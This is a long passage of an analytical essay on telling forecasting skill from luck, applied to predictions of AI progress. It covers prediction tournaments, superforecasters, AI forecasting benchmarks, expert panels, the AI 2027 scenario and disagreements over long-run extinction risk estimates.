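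NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains the finding similarly. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hint or trust their gut often do. In the survey data, the forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, according to Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

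Applying this to AI takes some care. Staying near the consensus is a sign of good judgment when the consensus is about right on average, but consensus forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too slow. Denrell and Fang's result is also about a listener who knows of one striking success. Someone who called an AI breakthrough early and whose other forecasts have also held up doesn't belong with the excitable investor, and checking those other forecasts is the way to tell them apart.

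### Why the best forecaster may not win

A contest in which everyone answers the same questions avoids some of these problems, because nobody can hide their misses. But Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions and found that the winner may not be among the most accurate contestants.

In his simulation of a 300-person contest, the most accurate contestant always stated the true probability. The least accurate was off by 30 points on every question, too high or too low at random, and the rest were spread evenly in between. When two people were compared, someone who was typically 10 points off beat someone who was 15 points off about three times in four. But the winner of the contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won.

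The best contestants all gave nearly perfect answers, so they got nearly the same score. If every question had a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors would add up to exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who said 30% or 70% at random would average a worse score of 29, with a typical spread of 1.8 either way. But if a couple of hundred people guessed this way, a few would happen to lean toward the actual outcome on most questions, and Aldous estimates that the winning score would be around 23. Perfect forecasters can't get that score, because they would answer 50% every time and always score 25.

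The result depends on contestants who are almost perfect. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestant was off by at least 10 or 15 percentage points, more accurate contestants did win more often, though the most accurate still won less often than people might expect. He also assumed that contestants err independently, whereas real contestants read the same news and tend to lean the same way. Even so, finishing first out of hundreds over 100 questions is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, and finishing near the top repeatedly is much better evidence.

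When the whole prize goes to the winner, a contest's results depend more on luck. MacKay points out that a contestant in second place near the end has a reason to give bolder probabilities than they believe, since they can win only by gambling.

### Does forecasting skill last?

We can test whether forecasters chosen for their past success were merely lucky, because if they were, they should fall back to the average the next time.

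The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away. Each year the project took the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams for the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics, and that for two years in a row their accuracy didn't fall back toward the average as expected.

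Tetlock's *Superforecasting* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have done so. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) and Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) repeat these figures from the book.

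If each year's score is a fixed amount of skill plus fresh luck, a correlation of 0.65 means that skill accounts for about 65% of the variance in people's scores in a year and luck for the other 35%. A forecaster who scores two standard deviations above average one year would be expected to score about 1.3 above average the next. This drop, called regression to the mean, happens because top scorers are usually both skilled and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over. Kokotajlo notes that some regression occurred.

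Some of the persistence came from the project rather than the people it picked. Superforecasters worked together in teams after their first good year, and Kokotajlo reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. This could have hidden a decline. But it's hard to believe that teamwork explains a rise from 2% to 70%.

Aldous thinks, based on his simulation, that picking out top performers deserves more scrutiny. But his simulated contestants give one forecast per question and differ only in how far off they are. In the real tournament, people could revise their forecasts as news came in, and some did this much more than others, which gave skilled forecasters more chances to show their skill. Kokotajlo also writes that the tournament used questions on which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, so few of them were too easy to distinguish better forecasters from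 worse ones.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend repeating the method when funding allows, by starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, also requires at least 100 questions before it considers certifying anyone, according to its chief executive, Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

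Very few people who talk about AI have answered 100 scored questions on any subject. Atanasov and Himmelstein review what else predicts accuracy when results are scarce, and rank the evidence roughly by strength. Past accuracy comes first, followed by agreement with a crowd's average forecast, behavior such as how often a person updates, and tests of reasoning and thinking style. Knowledge of the subject comes last, along with items on a résumé, which listeners usually see first.

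### A good score without much insight

Long forecasting records with many contestants now exist for AI systems, and they have led to an argument about what a good score means. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts hundreds of new questions to AI systems in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites where a crowd has already set a price or a probability.

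*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first comparison, put superforecasters ahead of AI by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute said the results fit equality better than an AI lead.

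Good Judgment objected at once. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check most of its objections themselves, because they are about the design of the test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Hatch adds that the newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty to make the comparison, and had already acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

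Dozens or hundreds of AI systems take part, and headlines report the best one, whose score may be partly luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster predicts that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Tests on shared questions avoid the problem of the old human scores. In early 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same 99 questions. The programs finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous such tournament they had been 20 points behind over 93 questions, which was a long enough record to show that the professionals were better. If the 1.25-point gap is real, the two teams would need to answer about 830 questions before the interval excluded zero. In the summer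 contest the gap fell to 0.26 points, and Wilson reports that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual program.

So the best AI forecasters are probably close to the best humans on questions like these, but it is harder to say whether they have worked out the answers themselves. ForecastBench shows every participant the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A model could get that result by copying the price and adjusting it slightly, much as York's head of department used the bookmakers' odds.

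ForecastBench publishes scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on market questions. The institute's own baseline models score 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 when they see it, so even then they would do better to repeat it. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no better than copying the price would.

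Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 entries. After a correction for running many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test is harsh on participants because it compares their forecasts with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price they saw.

Two entries beat even the newer price if the correction is left out: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Dominus argues that leaving it out is fair for both, since other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a good defense for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning, although their result rests on only 57 market questions. It is weak for Cassi's system because the institute singled that out for scoring so well on the market questions, and testing it again on largely the same questions adds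 little evidence of skill.

A better test of insight is whether combining a forecast with the market price beats the price alone, which a forecaster who only copies the price can't do. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 market questions, yet averaging its forecasts with the market's beat the market alone. Its forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price didn't already include.

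A copier's forecasts are still worth believing for a listener who has no other way to learn the price, but they add nothing for one who already knows it. Likewise, a commentator who quietly repeats the median forecast from Metaculus on every AI question will build a respectable record, and will be worth listening to for anyone who doesn't read Metaculus. But that record is no reason to prefer the commentator's opinion when it departs from the median, because they have no record of departing from it.

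## Who has been right about AI so far?

Since 2022, the median forecast has underestimated progress on most tests of what AI can do. People who expected faster progress have usually been closer, whether or not they had a strong forecasting record. But the evidence for their greater accuracy comes from fewer separate tests than it appears to, and their forecasts of how AI would affect the public and the economy have been much less consistent.

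### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most careful comparison so far between people with forecasting records and people with credentials. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute recruited the superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment. It recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. People who already worried about such threats were probably overrepresented. Eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students, so "expert" could be a generous label.

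Participants made forecasts alone and then joined teams, where they tried to persuade one another and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they had started, so the final forecasts still represent two different views of the future.

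By 2025, 38 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH, the Olympiad, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had put on the result that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
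|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. A reader who was undecided between the two groups' views in 2022 should then be more than 98% sure that the experts' view was better.

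But one better model can raise all four scores at once. If the two groups disagreed only about how quickly models would improve, the four results count as one result with a ratio between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the undecided reader should be only 68% to 79% sure. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.6 independent results, and the ratio would be roughly 5 to 1. All these figures are also calculated as if the organizers had asked, for each benchmark, whether AI would reach the exact score it later reached, which they couldn't have known to ask.

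The experts were wrong too, though less so than the superforecasters. If we again assume the four results were independent, they favor a forecaster who gave each one a 60% chance over the experts by 65 to 1. They favor the experts over the superforecasters by the same ratio.

The experts' lead disappeared over all 38 questions, on which superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

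Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both climate technology and AI, experts expected more from technology than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the AI results are better evidence about AI than about whether experts in general deserve more trust.

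Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule must have done very badly on MATH. Still, forecasters should get credit for foreseeing AI progress only if they do better than a line extended through past scores.

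Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even so, the evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that they beat the trend. Members of the educated public did far worse than the participants, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

The institute wrote the questions and the rules for resolving them before anyone knew the answers, so it couldn't have chosen questions to suit one group. Quoting only the four AI tests can still mislead readers, because the groups differed most on those.

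### One year ahead

Late in 2024, the AI Digest, an online publication, invited people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the 421 responses.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
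| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

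The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on SWE-bench and OSWorld. It was 20 points too low on Cybench. Some participants had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because high scores would attract scrutiny.

Annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, was nearly twice the forecast. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, since the companies were at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point, and it grew 4.8 times. Participants also expected Americans to report far more worry about technology than they did.

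They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so it determined how the questions resolved, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could be resolved.

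Most participants had heard about the survey on X or in the AI Digest's newsletter, so they weren't a representative sample. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median forecast was too low on three of the seven questions in the table, almost exactly right on two, and too high on two, which doesn't support any criticism that such people are credulous about AI. The organizers had also picked questions that would matter if AI soon automated its own development, as many participants expected. But the benchmark scores were public, so sympathetic organizers had little room to grade generously.

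In the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts about benchmarks than the rest, but they weren't more accurate. People with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Two well-known forecasters ranked well, with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra third and Peter Wildeford 14th. Cotra had registered predictions on December 13, 2024, and later graded them in public.

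### The panel that was too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more distinguished panel, which it has surveyed since June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy groups, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's forecasts look much worse than the AI Digest's.

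*Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first summary of its expert panel, reports that only 23% of the experts expected AI to have essentially mastered the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three-quarters of the superforecasters had expected AI to score less than 60% on the test's hard problems even in 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

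METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the longest software task that AI can finish 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 about what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast.

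Part of the difference between the two surveys comes from how far ahead the forecasts reach. The AI Digest asked about one year, while many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, and errors about growth compound over time. If something doubles every year and a forecaster expects it to grow by 50% a year, the forecast is 25% too low after one year and 76% too low after five.

Some participants in the AI Digest survey also had more recent information. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organizers updated the reference figures several weeks after opening it. People who answered late could see over half of the year's gain before they forecast.

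Neither explanation covers FrontierMath completely. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd told the panel that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of its members. So the panel expected a lower score than the survey's participants did, despite having at least six more months of evidence and a target date a year later. Who took part must also have mattered. The AI Digest's participants followed AI news closely enough to answer a voluntary survey about benchmarks, and they tended to expect fast progress, which was right in 2025. If progress had stalled, the panel's lower forecasts would have looked better than the survey's.

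The institute found almost no difference between the panel's economists and its computer scientists, so the economists did not noticeably slow the panel's forecasts. When it compared the expert groups question by question, it found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in the 2022 results, but that is a poor guide to their future forecasts because they have not stayed more cautious than experts. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030.

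The panel has been right about some slower changes. Most forecasters expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. They thought AI would assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Another concern is that the panel will judge some of its own forecasts. For one question, the institute described a world of rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that it best matched reality. The average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected its report after commenters objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The commenters included titotal, who had criticized the *AI 2027* simulation.

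### A scenario graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with enough dates and figures for others to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group checked its own forecast by calculating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. The biggest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where AI 2027 predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its writers judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, such as that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. The scenario also had the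 leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimate that the real lead was no more than two months.

People who grade themselves can choose flattering methods, and here the method mattered a good deal. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors rejected both figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. They averaged by category instead, which lowered their grade.

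They were less strict in another case. Progress on METR's task lengths ran at 66% of the pace on their original published graph, but that graph contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the pace their model implied. They reported both numbers. The 66% figure is the better one for judging the group's track record, because it measures progress against the forecast the group gave the public.

Todd cites a later estimate from the same group that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. He still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, because most others were too slow by a larger margin. On revenue, though, the scenario was too slow. By September 2026, it had its largest AI company at $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

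The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely path, but their median dates were later, and they moved those dates later still after seeing the slow results of 2025. Anyone comparing forecasters should therefore say whether they are grading the scenario or its authors' own probabilities, which implied slower progress and so would look worse on several measures.

### Todd's ranking and the mathematicians' problems

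In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it. Todd chose the questions, had answered many of them himself and had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, so the comparison suits his case. But most of the figures come from the institute's panel and public test scores, so others can check them, and he reports his own failures. Of five formal forecasts he graded, three results fell inside his stated range and two were far above it.

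He gives two reasons for his errors, both of which probably apply to many other people. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will guess too low.

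The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, a proof found with AI settled another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. P versus NP, perhaps the most famous problem in computer science, was still open late that month.

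A median date isn't enough to score a forecast, even one that missed by 28 years. The researchers' median was 2054, but their range could have been wide enough to give 2026 a reasonable chance. Todd's estimate is easier to grade. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. The institute's panel had been more hopeful than the researchers. Its median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of its experts put the chance at 30% or lower.

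These researchers are clearly domain experts, more so than many of the tournament's experts. Their error shows why the tournament's result doesn't support trusting AI specialists in general about the pace of AI. But AI researchers haven't always underestimated that pace. In an earlier survey, 352 AI scientists gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with what AI had done about six years later and judges that they got it "just right."

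Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. *Language models surprised us* reports that specialists who were surprised by language models in 2022 kept guessing too low afterwards.

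In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt's success was found by someone looking for a person who had been right, so it should be discounted as much as a run of ten correct coin calls found among 1,000 guessers. Marcus's dismissal was wrong, but that error should be discounted just as much, for the same reason.

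### Checking a skeptic

Many people who argue that AI is a bubble cite Ed Zitron, the analyst Bregman used to believe. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked Zitron's predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across. Luu says he has no strong view for or against AI progress, doesn't work for an AI company, and holds shares in AI companies only through index funds and some small early investments.

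Luu looks at the reasons behind predictions as well as the results. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that firms such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI out of desperation. In 2025, revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. In the first half of 2026 it rose 30%, 23% and 18%. Zitron's evidence about Meta was a web-traffic company's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall, and in Luu's experience traffic estimates are good only for rough comparisons.

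Luu acknowledges that a forecaster can be wrong for good reasons or right for bad ones. One who had good reasons but was unlucky may do better next time. Luu argues that Zitron's reasons are usually bad too, because the numbers in his posts don't amount to an argument.

Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* sums up Luu's list. The list contains wrong predictions up to November 2025, and most of the later ones are either not due yet or impossible to test. In a magazine interview, for example, Zitron said that without "insane financialization" language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. The three companies in the AI Digest survey had passed that rate by the end of 2025, but the claim can't be tested because nobody can say what their revenue would be without the part Zitron considers unreal. A forecaster who switches to such claims avoids further misses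 but can no longer improve their record.

Luu chose both Zitron and the predictions, and Zitron gave no probabilities, so there is no Brier score or comparison with anyone else. The failed forecasts about Meta, Google and Microsoft are also nearly a single forecast about large technology companies. Luu used a stricter method in an earlier study of futurists, people who predict technology decades ahead. He took the names from a Wikipedia list so that he couldn't pick the ones who suited him, and found that their predictions and reasoning were generally wrong. Many had been far too optimistic about technology.

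The results are a good reason to give little weight to Zitron's claims about the finances of technology companies. They are much weaker evidence about other skeptics. People who expected no large effect on employment by 2026 have been right so far, and it is still unknown whether investors will recover the money spent on data centers.

A website that grades optimists has the same weakness. By September 2026, only one of the five settled forecasts on the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had come true, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The misses included a forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site records "the loudest public predictions about AI," which tend to be extreme, so its results are weak evidence that people generally exaggerate AI progress, and the tournament and the panel suggest the opposite. A collection of the loudest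 dismissals of AI, including "pure fantasy," might have just as low a success rate.

### Changes of mind in November 2026

Three prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier within a few weeks. In a November 10 update from the AI Futures Project, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Before that, the highest probability any of them had given for its arrival before 2029 was 50%. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

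Nobody can score the new dates yet, and they aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because all three forecasters were responding to the same few months of news. Patel gave the advances in mathematics as a major reason, and the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company.

A history of revisions can reveal something about a forecaster before any outcome is known. Someone who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now, so a good forecaster's changes shouldn't follow a predictable direction. The size of the changes matters too. If the forecaster starts with probability p and eventually learns the answer, then on average:

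total of the squared changes = p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 20%, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.16 on average, including the last jump to 0 or 1. Suppose a commentator goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again as the headlines change. The squared changes already add up to 0.27 before the final jump. This could happen once by bad luck, but a commentator who did it habitually would be overreacting. Someone who raised the same probability by two points every month for a year would be underreacting, because listeners could have predicted each rise.

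In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier at least twice. This suggests that it overreacted somewhat to the slow results of 2025. If its next few revisions also move the dates earlier, it will look slow to respond to good news about AI. Most of its published changes are to dates instead of probabilities, so the formula can't be applied exactly. Patel and Sentinel each made one large change, which is too little to show a pattern.

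Not all forecasters changed their forecasts. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and put full automation of work most likely around 2040. Erdil has long held that benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing workers, so years of surprisingly high scores count less against that view than against predictions of low scores.

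The AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Erdil gives a 20% chance for a deadline one year later, so his figure for the project's deadline must be 20% or less. If we take the project's figure as 50%, the likelihood ratio will be at least 2.5 in the project's favor if the event happens, and between 1.6 and 2 in Erdil's favor if it doesn't.

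## Does near-term accuracy earn trust on long-run AI risk?

By the start of 2028, either the AI Futures Project or Erdil will look more accurate on how soon AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks. More people will then probably listen to that forecaster on the much larger question of whether AI will cause human extinction this century. They will be assuming that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, and from a few years ahead to many decades ahead. Trusting superforecasters on extinction requires both assumptions, because they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a couple of years. An AI specialist with a good record of forecasting benchmarks has shown skill in a more closely related subject, but not over many decades.

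Estimates of long-run AI risk depend heavily on whom one trusts. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median domain expert put it at about 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other threat, and closest on nuclear war. The gap barely changed over months of debate, although the institute paid bonuses for persuading others. Some experts were absent from the debate because 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The estimates are also old, since participants last updated them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

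### Accuracy and worry were unrelated

The organizers hoped scores on short-run questions would help show whose long-run estimates deserved more trust. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants didn't tend toward high or low estimates.

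Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run forecasts, but testing that would require outcomes from 2100. The correlation shows only that accurate and inaccurate forecasters have much the same range of opinions. So even a reader who is sure that skill carries over can't use these scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

The missing correlation may also come partly from poor measurement. Luck in the scores hides some of any real relationship:

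observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in scores that comes from skill)

Suppose better forecasters tend to worry less, with a true correlation of −0.3. If skill accounts for 65% of the variance in scores, as the year-to-year figures from the Good Judgment Project suggest for that tournament, researchers would see a correlation of about −0.24. If skill accounts for only 20%, they would see about −0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.15 or more in either direction only about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers would therefore probably notice −0.24 but could easily miss −0.13.

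The tournament's accuracy scores were probably fairly noisy, because it had only 38 questions, many about rare events that didn't happen, and scores on the four well-known AI tests partly rose together. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a strong link between accuracy and worry, but weak evidence against a modest one.

A longer list of similar questions might not have helped much, because the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both camps expect roughly the same benchmark scores and spending on computers, any outcome on those measures has a likelihood ratio near 1 between the camps.

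Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried other participants were. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. That explanation is plausible, but it also applies to people whose estimates are too low, since their long-range forecasts won't be scored before 2100 either.

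As another early indicator of reliability, the institute measured how well participants predicted one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Predicting others well may be a sign of good judgment. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with typical opinions will predict the crowd well without knowing anything special about the future.

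Very small probabilities pose another problem. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But ordinary forecasting questions give superforecasters little practice at telling 0.4% from 0.004%. Someone who assigns 0.4% to 250 separate events should expect one of them to happen, so checking their calibration properly would take well over a thousand such forecasts.

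### Larsen's case for ignoring superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a member of the AI Futures Project, argued in 2026 that other people should treat superforecasters' views on AI and its risks as "basically no update." Larsen accepts four grounds for deferring to someone. The first is a visibly good record on the exact subject, since people are often sensible about their specialty and wild about everything else. The second is coming from a field, such as mathematics, that selects people strictly for being right. The third is repeatedly making clear, sound arguments that change the listener's mind. The fourth is being much smarter than the listener and probably honest.

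In Larsen's view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly forecast benchmark scores that were too low. Becoming a superforecaster is a far weaker test of being right than becoming a mathematician. The main argument Larsen has heard from them about extinction is that new technologies hardly ever cause it, but Larsen thinks superintelligence is more like the arrival of a smarter species than another technology. As for general intelligence, Larsen would defer to a superforecaster no more than to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

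Larsen's group publishes forecasts that compete with those of superforecasters, so Larsen has a stake in the conclusion. But readers can check the benchmark results independently, and superforecasters did underestimate them.

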